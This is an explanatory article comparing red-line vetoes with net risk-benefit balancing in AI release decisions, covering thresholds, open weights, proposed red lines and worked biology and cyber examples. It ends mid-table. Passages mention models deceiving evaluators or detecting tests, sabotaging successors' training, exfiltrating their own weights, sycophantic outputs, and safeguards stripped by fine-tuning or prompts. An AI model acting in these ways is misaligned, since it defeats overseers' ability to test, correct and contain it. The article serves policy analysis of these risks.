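# Red-line vetoes and net balancing in AI model release decisions

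## The two decision rules and the terms they rest on

Red-line vetoes and net balancing are two rules by which an AI developer can decide whether to release a model. Their results differ most for models that are both very useful and very dangerous. Suppose a new model speeds up drug research, but tests show it would also seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a model which helps scientists develop new medicines might also help terrorists develop new toxins. Because the two abilities draw on much the same knowledge, the developer cannot count on removing all of the danger without losing some of the benefit.

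Under a red-line veto, the developer blocks release if any listed risk exceeds its limit, whatever the benefits. Under net balancing, the developer adds up risks and benefits across all domains and releases the model if the benefits outweigh the risks. Neither rule is generally accepted. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare established risk-management standards with the practice of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They find it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

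### The rules in symbols

Let Rᵢ stand for the expected harm from risk i. Expected harm is severity multiplied by likelihood, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of size 12,000 counts as 12. Let Tᵢ stand for the limit on that risk, and B for the total expected benefit. Then:

- **Red-line veto:** release only if Rᵢ ≤ Tᵢ for every risk i.
- **Net balancing:** release only if B > R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ.

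In this example, the risk limits are 5 for biology, 25 for cyberattacks and 20 for fraud. Risks and benefits are all measured in the same invented unit.

| | Benefit | Biology (limit 5) | Cyber (limit 25) | Fraud (limit 20) | Net | Red-line veto | Net balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 100 | 12 | 20 | 15 | +53 | blocks | permits |
| Model Y | 30 | 4 | 20 | 15 | −9 | permits | blocks |

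Model X has a benefit of 100 and total harms of 47, so it passes the balance by 53. The veto blocks its release because its biology risk is more than twice the limit, and would do so even if its benefit were 1,000. Model Y stays within every limit, so the veto does not block it, but it fails the balance because its harms of 39 exceed its benefit of 30.

Each rule thus permits a release that the other refuses, so the veto is not simply the stricter of the two. The veto does not include B, so a model of little use can pass it. A developer who wants to stop both models needs a combined rule that applies limits first and then weighs the options that pass.

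The rules also require different measurements. Net balancing works only if the developer can express a death, an emptied bank account and a new medicine in the same unit. Under a veto, the developer only has to measure each risk in the unit of its own limit, so it could measure biological risk in deaths and fraud in dollars. Koessler and colleagues still see an advantage in using common units for limits, because they let a developer hold different risks to the same level and allocate safety effort consistently.

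Some risk managers use weighted sums, in which certain harms count for more than others. If each unit of biological harm counted 5.5 times, Model X would fail the balance as well, because its harms would total 101 (66 for biology plus 35 for the other two risks). A weighted balance is still not a veto, since a benefit of 102 would reverse the result.

### What a limit can measure

Rᵢ can stand for several quantities, and a veto's strictness depends on which one the developer picks. Developers most often use a capability threshold, a limit defined by what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A developer can test for such an ability before release, but the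 test doesn't measure how many people want these weapons, how capable those people are, or how well society has prepared for an attack.

A risk threshold covers those factors because it defines the limit directly as a likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries set limits this way. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, but they judge present estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base a release decision on. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

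Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains after the developer has applied them. Suppose that Model X's biology figure of 12 is inherent, and that a filter for dangerous questions reduces it to 4. Model X now meets a limit of 5 on residual risk, although the filter hasn't changed what the underlying model can do.

For the same reason, a capability threshold is often a condition on release rather than a ban. As Koessler and colleagues describe it, a developer may go ahead if the model's capabilities are below the threshold, or if they are above it and adequate safety measures are in place. A ban would rule out release in the second case. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how AI developers change their safety policies, records one developer moving from a ban to a condition. The earlier policy ruled out external release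 of any model that reached a "high" risk threshold, but the later one allows deployment if the developer has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to that of a moderate or lower model. Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers' current policies stop release at a threshold, while others require stronger safeguards at each successive threshold.

The conditional version is weaker than the ban, but it is still a red-line veto as long as the developer does not consider benefits in the decision. It becomes net balancing once the developer may accept a residual risk above the limit because the model is useful enough.

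A limit can also apply to absolute risk, which is the total risk from one model or from the industry's models combined. The scope matters because one developer's models can stay well within a limit while the industry's combined risk exceeds it, and no developer can bring the combined risk down alone.

### Uplift, marginal risk and the baseline

Much of the danger in the biological case comes from uplift, which is how much the model improves someone's chance of doing harm compared with the tools they would otherwise have. If a small group would succeed once in a thousand attempts with textbooks and a search engine, and three times in a thousand with the model, the uplift is two in a thousand. Saying that the model triples the danger sounds worse but leaves out how likely the harm is. Koessler and colleagues advise stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks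 is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Marginal risk applies the same comparison to a release as a whole. It is the risk that the release adds to what existing models and tools already impose. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their probability directly. The difficulty is choosing the baseline. The paper lists human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model as options. Even policies that sound similar can use different baselines. Microsoft's explicitly includes currently available open-weight models, whereas Amazon's refers to publicly available research and existing tools, which may or may not include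 other companies' models.

The baseline can decide the outcome. Suppose Model X's biology figure of 12 measures the added harm compared with a world without modern AI, and models already on the market would supply 9 of those 12 units. Model X's marginal risk is then only 3 compared with today's tools, so it passes a limit of 5 that it would fail under the older baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they don't consistently specify which of these baselines they use. Anthropic does name one for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, giving as an example a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

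A net balance has to measure harms and benefits against the same baseline. If existing models already supply most of the harm, they may also supply most of the benefit, and B would then shrink along with the risks.

Small marginal risks can also accumulate. Under a limit of 5 units per release, four successive releases that each add 3 units would all be allowed, but together they would add 12. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that total risk can rise substantially in this way even when every step looks acceptable.

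### Why publishing the weights makes the choice sharper

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds. A developer that releases open weights publishes those numbers for anyone to download, modify and run. Outside researchers can then examine the model's internals, hospitals or companies can run it without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and people with modest budgets can adapt it to languages that large developers neglect. These benefits are considerable, so publication can raise B. It also raises the risks in a way that undermines residual risk as a measure.

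Safeguards do not reliably survive publication. Many are outside the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch these off. Safeguards inside the model last somewhat longer, but users can remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

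Removing hazardous material from the training data works better than adding defences after training, because a user cannot reactivate what the model never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning. An attacker can still give the model the missing information at the time of use.

A developer who publishes Model X's weights should therefore score its residual biology risk at 12 rather than 4, because users can remove the filter that lowered it. Tse and colleagues conclude more generally that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a model the developer keeps under its own control.

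Publication is also irreversible. Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its GPT-4o model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because copies would remain on private computers even if hosting sites took theirs down. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats their misuse as a shared international interest because both the files and the risks cross borders freely.

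A developer who wrongly withholds the weights can publish them later, losing the benefits of release in the meantime, but one who wrongly publishes them cannot correct the mistake. The estimates of B and Rᵢ therefore have to hold for as long as copies of the weights exist, including for whatever other people build from them.

### Forms of release between withholding and publishing

Most developers have options between secrecy and publication. A company can keep a model for internal use or open it to vetted users such as security researchers. It can also offer hosted access, where the public uses the model through an application or by sending requests from their own software, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which is riskier because fine-tuning can override the model's safeguards even if no one obtains the weights.

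A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse and act on it. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that Anthropic had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The publisher of an open-weight model would probably not have known about this use and could not have stopped their access.

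A veto can block one of these forms and allow another. In September 2026, Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the public but released it to a limited group, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered broader hosted access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, conclude that the question is often which release channel to use rather than whether to release.

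Limiting a model to internal use does not necessarily make it safe, because a ban on external release does not address risks that arise inside the company. For example, Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings. It expects the threshold to apply in the near term mostly to systems used heavily within AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions than about public releases.

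Both rules therefore need figures for each form of release. Suppose that Model X has its original benefit of 100 and a biology risk of 12 if the developer publishes the weights. Hosted access reduces the benefit to 90, because some users cannot run the model on their own machines, but keeps the biology risk at 4, because the filter stays on. Cyber risk stays at 20 and fraud risk at 15 in both cases. The veto then permits hosted access and blocks publication. Net balancing permits both, and a developer who picks the higher total will publish the weights, which have a net benefit of 53, compared with 51 for hosted access.

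## The case for letting one unacceptable risk block release

The developer in the last example gains 10 units of benefit and accepts 8 more units of biological risk by publishing Model X's weights instead of hosting the model. Supporters of a red-line veto object to the exchange itself, so better figures would not change their minds. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) write in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that "Intolerable risks are absolute". They argue that no benefit could excuse a developer from reasonable efforts to avoid such risks.

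### Irreversible harm, consent and limits that outsiders can check

Much product regulation corrects mistakes after the fact, when an injured customer sues or a regulator imposes a fine and the manufacturer changes the product. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. It therefore argues that developers should have to prove before deployment that a system will stay within its limits.

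Irreversibility cannot justify a veto by itself. Every death is irreversible, yet societies permit cars, and a developer using net balancing could give the harm of a pandemic enormous weight. Supporters of a veto also need a reason why no benefit could be large enough to outweigh the risk, and many point to consent. Most of the people an engineered pandemic would kill never agreed to the model's release, and many would never have used it. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that "private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough'". It points out that food and drug manufacturers don't have the final word on the safety of their own products.

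According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic arguably meets this condition, since most people both create the danger and gain from the roads. A positive net balance isn't enough to meet it, because one group could receive all the benefits while another bears all the risks. Benefits still count under Hansson's condition, and a model that cured diseases among the people it endangered might satisfy it. Everyone cannot have a veto over every risk, because any government that permits a slightly polluting technology exposes people who never consented. The argument from consent is therefore strongest where the possible harm is catastrophic and the people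 exposed gain little.

Outsiders can also check a limit more easily than a net balance. To verify a net balance, an auditor would have to examine the developer's estimate of every benefit, whereas a limit requires only the relevant risk test. The OECD essay describes how to make a limit precise enough to check. Experts define one case that is clearly acceptable and another that clearly isn't, then study examples to narrow the grey area between them. This method suits a ban on self-replication because copying is an identifiable action. It works less well for "power-seeking", since a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power might count.

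Once the limit is clear, the developer must show that its system complies, much as a nuclear operator must show that failure is very unlikely before starting a reactor. The essay concedes that developers of many current language models probably couldn't do this, because they cannot explain how the models reach their outputs or rule out every way of defeating the safeguards. Applied literally, its standard would block many models already in use.

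Rivals may also find it easier to agree on a limit than on a balance, because they don't have to agree on what the benefits are worth. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes red lines as the lowest common denominator among states. It cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments negotiated during the Cold War. Fixing the limit in advance also prevents a developer from quietly reconsidering it when a profitable model is ready.

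### The Berkeley thresholds

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend limits in eight domains. The table condenses them and adds what each one measures.

| Domain | A model crosses the limit if it… | What the limit measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature and manuals for planning or carrying out an attack | Capability |
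| Cyberattacks | can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, or changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop | Capability and its effects |
| Autonomy | can copy itself, take its own weights outside the developer's control, or substantially accelerate AI research | Capability |
| Persuasion and manipulation | makes fraud more effective than existing techniques do, or spreads misinformation that causes immediate severe harm | Capability and harm |
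| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety | Capability |
| Toxicity | complies with requests for illegal toxic content, or has outputs strongly linked to large-scale violence | Behaviour and harm |
| Discrimination | exceeds accepted measures of bias and produces substantially unequal outcomes | Harm |
| Socioeconomic disruption | can displace so many jobs, without adequate mitigation, that large groups have no means to subsist | Capability and social response |

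The case for a checkable veto is much stronger in some of these domains than in others. A developer can test whether a model crosses the weapons limit before release, but can't do the same for the last one, because it depends partly on whether a government introduces something like a basic income.

For weapons, Raman and colleagues would treat a model as intolerable if it raised an adversary's probability of success at any relevant stage of an attack by at least 25 percentage points. They apply the same threshold when experts instead score attack plans for accuracy or completeness. When testers compare people with experts, the limit is half the gap between novice and expert performance, provided that this is a rise of at least 10 points.

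The paper calls these levels "substantial" and places them below a "severe" level, at which a novice would perform like an expert. The gap is a safety margin for errors in testing and for improvements that users make after release. The paper also suggests that developers may compare the limit with the top of the estimated range rather than the average. A developer who did so would need a larger study if the estimated uplift were 18 points but could be as high as 27.

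Even so, 25 percentage points is a generous allowance for a weapon that could kill millions. A model could raise a novice's chance of success from 1% to 20%, making success 20 times as likely, and still stay within that part of the limit.

Some of the proposed limits assess risk without counting safeguards, because users can get around nearly all safeguards with cleverly worded prompts or further training. Under these limits, Model X's filter would not count, so the veto would block hosted access as well as publication.

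Raman and colleagues offer a more tentative test for deception. If a model can tell an evaluation from real use at least 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, its developer should stop scaling it up unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned with human intentions. They acknowledge that a deceptive model could defeat the test by answering at random.

Under the paper's proposal, crossing some thresholds would lead to stronger risk management rather than an immediate halt. For risks below the intolerable level, it recommends that regulators give guidance on weighing risks against benefits. It also recommends involving outsiders in setting the limits. The paper cites a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set such thresholds, and almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment when a model crossed one.

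### The Global Call and the Athens meeting

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories ask governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed at the launch, and the totals have since passed 300 and 90. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoğlu, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, signed as individuals. Neither company has signed as an organisation, although Z.AI has.

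The organisers don't endorse any particular red line, but they give examples of two kinds. Bans on uses restrict what people do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. These bans seldom settle a release decision, because a developer can release a general-purpose model even if governments must not let it control missiles. Bans on behaviours apply to the systems themselves and can block release. One example would prohibit deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction.

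The organisers define red lines as prohibitions that hold under any circumstances, yet several of their examples have conditions. They would prohibit the "uncontrolled" release of offensive cyber agents, and self-replication "without explicit human authorization". Safeguards can also count towards compliance. In the OECD essay's version of the biological red line, a system must refuse every request for help with weapons, even from users who try to trick it. This limits residual risk, because the model may have the dangerous knowledge as long as it never provides it. Model X could pass if its filter were reliable enough, although the essay's standard would require far stronger proof than developers can now give.

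The organisers propose enforcement through a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to set voluntary thresholds, and the organisers want to build on these. The steps they suggest for the end of 2026 would only open treaty negotiations, which is more modest than their headline demand.

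The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports on a later attempt to make the idea specific. The Future Society, a nonprofit that helps run the Global Call, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries at the Athens Roundtable in London on 4 December 2025. They discussed seven domains: manipulation and children's safety, loss of control, CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and human rights. The report's proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

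The proposed red lines variously limit capabilities, uses and residual risk. Participants proposed a capability limit that would ban deploying any model that can communicate through hidden signals, and use limits that would ban letting AI decide criminal sentences or launch nuclear weapons. The CBRN proposal limits residual risk, because it forbids answers that help someone make a weapon and suggests technical guardrails to prevent them. The same model could therefore pass the Athens red line on weapons and fail the Berkeley one.

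The participants acknowledged that any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary because AI already contributes to AI development. They also said that a model might behave well in tests and pursue other goals elsewhere, and that governments would probably claim exemptions for national security. Many thought red lines could remain purely symbolic without technical means of verification, and there was strong support for mandatory independent testing before deployment. Most saw more promise in procurement rules and existing laws than in waiting for an ambitious treaty.

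### Constraints and the problem of small chances

The veto draws on an old idea in ethics that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. Philosophers call a prohibition on such an act a constraint. Someone who accepts a constraint against killing may not kill one innocent person even to prevent several other killings. Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, among others, held that some constraints are absolute. An absolute constraint might forbid an AI developer from releasing a model that would give someone the means of mass murder, even if the model would save more lives through new medicines.

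A veto is difficult to apply because a developer never knows that a release will lead to mass murder, only that it might. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise this problem for absolute constraints in general. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out the possible answers and finds fault with each. A constraint that forbids any chance of the terrible result forbids nearly everything, since almost every act has some tiny chance of causing a death, while one that applies only when the result is certain almost never applies. The remaining option is a threshold, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe, above which the act is forbidden whatever the benefits.

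Jackson and Smith object to thresholds with an example of two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each one only by shooting. You believe you may kill a deliberate attacker but never someone who is unaware of the danger, and you cannot tell which these skiers are. Suppose your threshold is a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one, but the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so you may not shoot both. If you could hit both with one bullet, the threshold would forbid that shot even though it would have the same result as two permitted ones.

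AI releases can add up in the same way. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe per release, and a developer makes ten releases that each carry an independent 0.9% chance. Every release passes. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.009)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.991¹⁰ ≈ 8.6%.

The rule would block a single release with a 2% chance of catastrophe, yet it permits ten releases with a 0.9% chance each, which together are more than four times as dangerous. After 77 such releases, a catastrophe would be more likely than not. These figures assume that the risks are independent. If all ten models could fail only through the same weakness in society's defences, their combined risk could be as low as 0.9%. However the risks are related, the combined risk of the ten releases cannot exceed 9%, the sum of their individual risks.

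### How far the replies succeed

A capability threshold avoids part of the problem because a developer can apply it without banning every release that might end badly. But models just below the threshold still carry some risk, and the threshold doesn't stop those risks from accumulating.

A fixed baseline can help catch risk that accumulates as models build on one another. Raman and colleagues warn that comparing each new model with existing ones could let total risk grow exponentially, and they reject such comparisons for successive open-weight releases in particular. Suppose each model in a series raises an attacker's chance of success by 5 points over the one before. No model comes near the 25-point limit when compared with its predecessor, but the fifth reaches it when compared with a fixed baseline of books and internet searches. A fixed baseline does not help with separate dangers,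 such as small risks from a biological model and a cyber model.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch try to rescue the threshold by applying it to the risk each individual faces instead of the risk that anyone at all is harmed. This permits shooting both skiers, because neither faces more than a 9% chance of being killed while innocent. Huemer replies that this rule favours spreading risk across more people. With a 10% limit, it would forbid an attack with a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person but permit the destruction of one city chosen at random from ten, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The proposal also helps little with pandemics, because ten risky releases endanger the same people ten times.

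Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* defends judging each choice separately and accepts that the combined risk may exceed the threshold. The paper's own example shows the drawback of this view. A thousand people each take an independent 1% risk of killing someone innocent in order to save ten others. Each choice looks acceptable, but the chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 99.996%. A society might accept that for ordinary risks, but it couldn't sensibly do so for a harm it can suffer only once.

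Another approach puts a ceiling on benefits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, saving any number of lives counts for at most 100 units, while killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. Unlike weights alone, the ceiling ensures that no benefit can justify a certain killing, while a large enough benefit can still justify up to a 10% chance of one.

If we replace the killing with a catastrophe and the developer evaluates its releases as a series, the ceiling also limits how much risk can accumulate across them. Ten releases with a 0.9% risk each have an expected harm of 86 units, which a large benefit could still outweigh, but no benefit could outweigh the 103 units expected from twelve. But the developer must still estimate benefits, and someone has to choose the ceiling, which may be as arbitrary as choosing a threshold.

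The most direct reply is to limit the total risk across releases. To keep the combined chance of catastrophe over ten releases below 1%, a developer could allow each about 0.1%. If the first release carried a 0.9% risk, only about 0.1% would remain for all the others. Huemer objects that such a limit would shut down the criminal courts, because even a very careful system will convict some innocent people over millions of trials. The objection is weaker for frontier AI because a developer makes far fewer major releases and can plan them. A developer can also remove some of the risk from the total by withdrawing a hosted model, though not an open-weight one.

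The risk allowance still has to specify the time period it covers. An allowance of 1% a year, used in full every year, gives a 39% chance of catastrophe over 50 years, so a society that wanted to keep long-run risk low would have to reduce the allowance over time.

Huemer also asks whose risks count, which is harder to answer. If each developer counts only its own releases, ten companies can each take a 0.9% risk and together reach the same 8.6%. If they all share one total, a company may have to withhold a fairly safe model because a competitor has already used up the allowance. Huemer considers this absurd for juries, whose standard of proof shouldn't depend on what other juries have decided. It is less absurd for companies that endanger the same public, but someone with authority over all of them would have to track the total and divide the allowance.

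## The case for weighing all risks and benefits together

A red-line veto gives no weight to the people a withheld model could have helped, and even a well-managed allowance for risk would leave them out. Economists call the benefits given up by a choice its opportunity cost. Here, the losses include treatments that researchers find later or never, and software flaws that nobody repairs.

The benefits lost by delaying a model's release could be large. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from Covid-19 in their first year, an average of about 280,000 a week. A better AI model wouldn't have shortened the clinical trials or built the factories, so this is not an estimate of how many lives AI could have saved. But it does show that even a short delay to a vaccine in a pandemic can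 lead to many deaths.

Supporters of a veto can reply that failing to save someone is not as bad as helping to kill someone. Supporters of net balancing can accept this and give extra weight to deaths that the developer helped to cause, but they insist on also giving some weight to the deaths that a release would prevent.

### Where the argument comes from

Much of the debate starts from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which examines the marginal risk of open-weight models and describes benefits that a list of dangers would miss. For example, if many applications depend on one company's model, a single flaw can make them all fail together. A wider choice of adaptable models reduces that danger.

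Kapoor and colleagues' framework for assessing misuse has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences society already has. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six of them incomplete.

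The framework does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, partly because they knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model this way. They judged the risk considerable for sexualised images made without consent, because people had already adapted open image models to depict specific victims, and such models can run on a phone.

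The conclusion about security flaws is now out of date. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. Mythos Preview was not an open model, but the result shows how quickly these abilities have grown.

Kapoor and colleagues didn't offer their framework as a rule for release. They pointed out that it has no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out the opportunity cost of withholding a model, and cannot cover dangers nobody has foreseen. Later work has filled only some of these gaps. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues propose a combined rule, in which developers weigh the added risk of publishing weights against the added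 benefit but suspend release of any model that crosses a red line.

### Zuckerberg's case for wide release

Meta has also combined limits with balancing. In February 2025, its *Our Approach to Frontier AI* announced risk thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, and added that the company considers benefits as part of its framework. The approach extends beyond open-weight models, since Anthropic writes a risk-benefit determination for models it hosts itself.

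Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a much broader argument in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks safety depends on a balance of power. A single person with a superhuman AI hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, defenders would use theirs to make all systems more secure. He thinks the most dangerous outcome would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. If he is right, withholding a model creates a risk that limits on misuse would not account for.

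On biology, Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would focus on controlling physical materials and approving new treatments faster, and would change course if harmful cases began to appear.

The essay's weakest argument is its appeal to the good record so far. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) attributes the rarity of bioterrorist attacks by individuals to technical barriers, including laboratory skills that future models might teach. If so, a good record from before those models existed is poor evidence of what will happen once they do. Waiting for harmful cases is also risky with open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them once a case appears.

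Zuckerberg's essay also served Meta's interests. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models that run on a laptop, on the same day. But Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that gains nothing from Meta's success and has tried to destroy what it calls Meta's surveillance business, agreed that open models help prevent a small elite from controlling everything. The technology newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the systems themselves may escape control, a danger that wider distribution would not obviously reduce.

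Zuckerberg accepts that models need some safety boundaries, so he does not propose pure net balancing either. He says Meta's independent directors will approve the company's release criteria and review whether each model meets them.

### When attackers and defenders use the same model

Cybersecurity is the clearest example for balancers, because the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and the people who fix them. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as with Anthropic's previous model. A limit based only on what attackers could do would not take these repairs into account.

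Giving everyone the same model doesn't necessarily make everyone safer. Landolt and colleagues model a race in which an attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. When both sides moved together from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent, and the defender's losses fell only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22 units. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had the model before it, the defender's losses fell to 9.47.

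These results count against Zuckerberg's claim that universal access favours defenders. They also count against a permanent veto, because withholding the AI model from both sides gives defenders no head start. In one version of the simulation, the best policy gave defenders about 168 days of exclusive access. The figures are only suggestive, because the success rates come from GPT-5.1 playing five kinds of security expert, and the simulated race involves at most three flaws at a time.

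Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks which groups would find another way to get a similar ability. A state agency or a criminal organisation might steal the weights, copy a hosted model or use a foreign one, while volunteers who maintain widely used software often can't. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the model is worth q to it, then the ability that release adds after t years is

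q × e^(−λt).

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, release would add 0.39q for attackers and 0.50q for defenders, so defenders gain more if the model is equally useful to both. But amateur attackers who could never have found a substitute gain almost all of q. A model that deters few of them could therefore do more harm than good, even if it barely helps a hostile state.

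### The steps of a net judgment

A developer who wanted to apply net balancing properly would have to do five things:

1. List every domain that release would affect, including those in which the model reduces harm.
2. Estimate each harm and benefit against what would happen without the release. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this for harms: experts make individual estimates, discuss them, revise them, and give a range as well as a best guess.
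3. Choose weights that put deaths, money, privacy and knowledge on one scale.
4. Allow for effects that change one another, such as a faster vaccine that also reduces deaths from a deliberate attack.
5. Add up the results.

In symbols, the developer releases the model if

v₁ΔB₁ + … + vₘΔBₘ > w₁ΔR₁ + … + wₙΔRₙ,

where each Δ is a difference between release and no release, and v and w are the weights. Risks that tend to occur together don't change this expected total as long as each keeps its own size and likelihood. They do make a very bad total more likely, which matters to a developer who gives catastrophes extra weight.

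The ranking of release policies can depend heavily on the assumptions used. Commey compared four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards ranked best in 43.6% and controlled access in 18.3%. These shares depend on which assumptions Commey allowed, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access ranked best in 7.7% of cases with a narrower range of assumptions and in 32.3% with a wider range.

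### A biology case

A model could help both vaccine designers and people who want to start an epidemic. Righetti considers a model that helps to plan attacks and raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. He estimates that, without further safeguards, it would raise the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert expected the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people to rise by a similar amount, from 0.3% to 1.5%.

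Quantifying the benefits requires invented figures. Suppose natural pandemics kill an average of 200,000 people a year, equivalent to a 2% annual chance of ten million deaths. Suppose also that the model speeds up vaccine design enough to avert 10% of deaths in any epidemic, natural or deliberate.

Deaths from natural pandemics then fall from 200,000 to 180,000 a year. Deaths from attacks rise from 2,000 to 12,600, which is Righetti's 14,000 less the 10% that faster vaccines avert. Total deaths fall from 202,000 to 192,600, so releasing the model saves 9,400 lives a year even though attacks kill six times as many people. A strict limit on biological risk would block this model, and more people would die as a result.

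The result depends on the 10%, for which there is no good evidence:

| Share of deaths that faster vaccines avert | Natural-pandemic deaths averted per year | Attack deaths added per year | Net lives saved per year |
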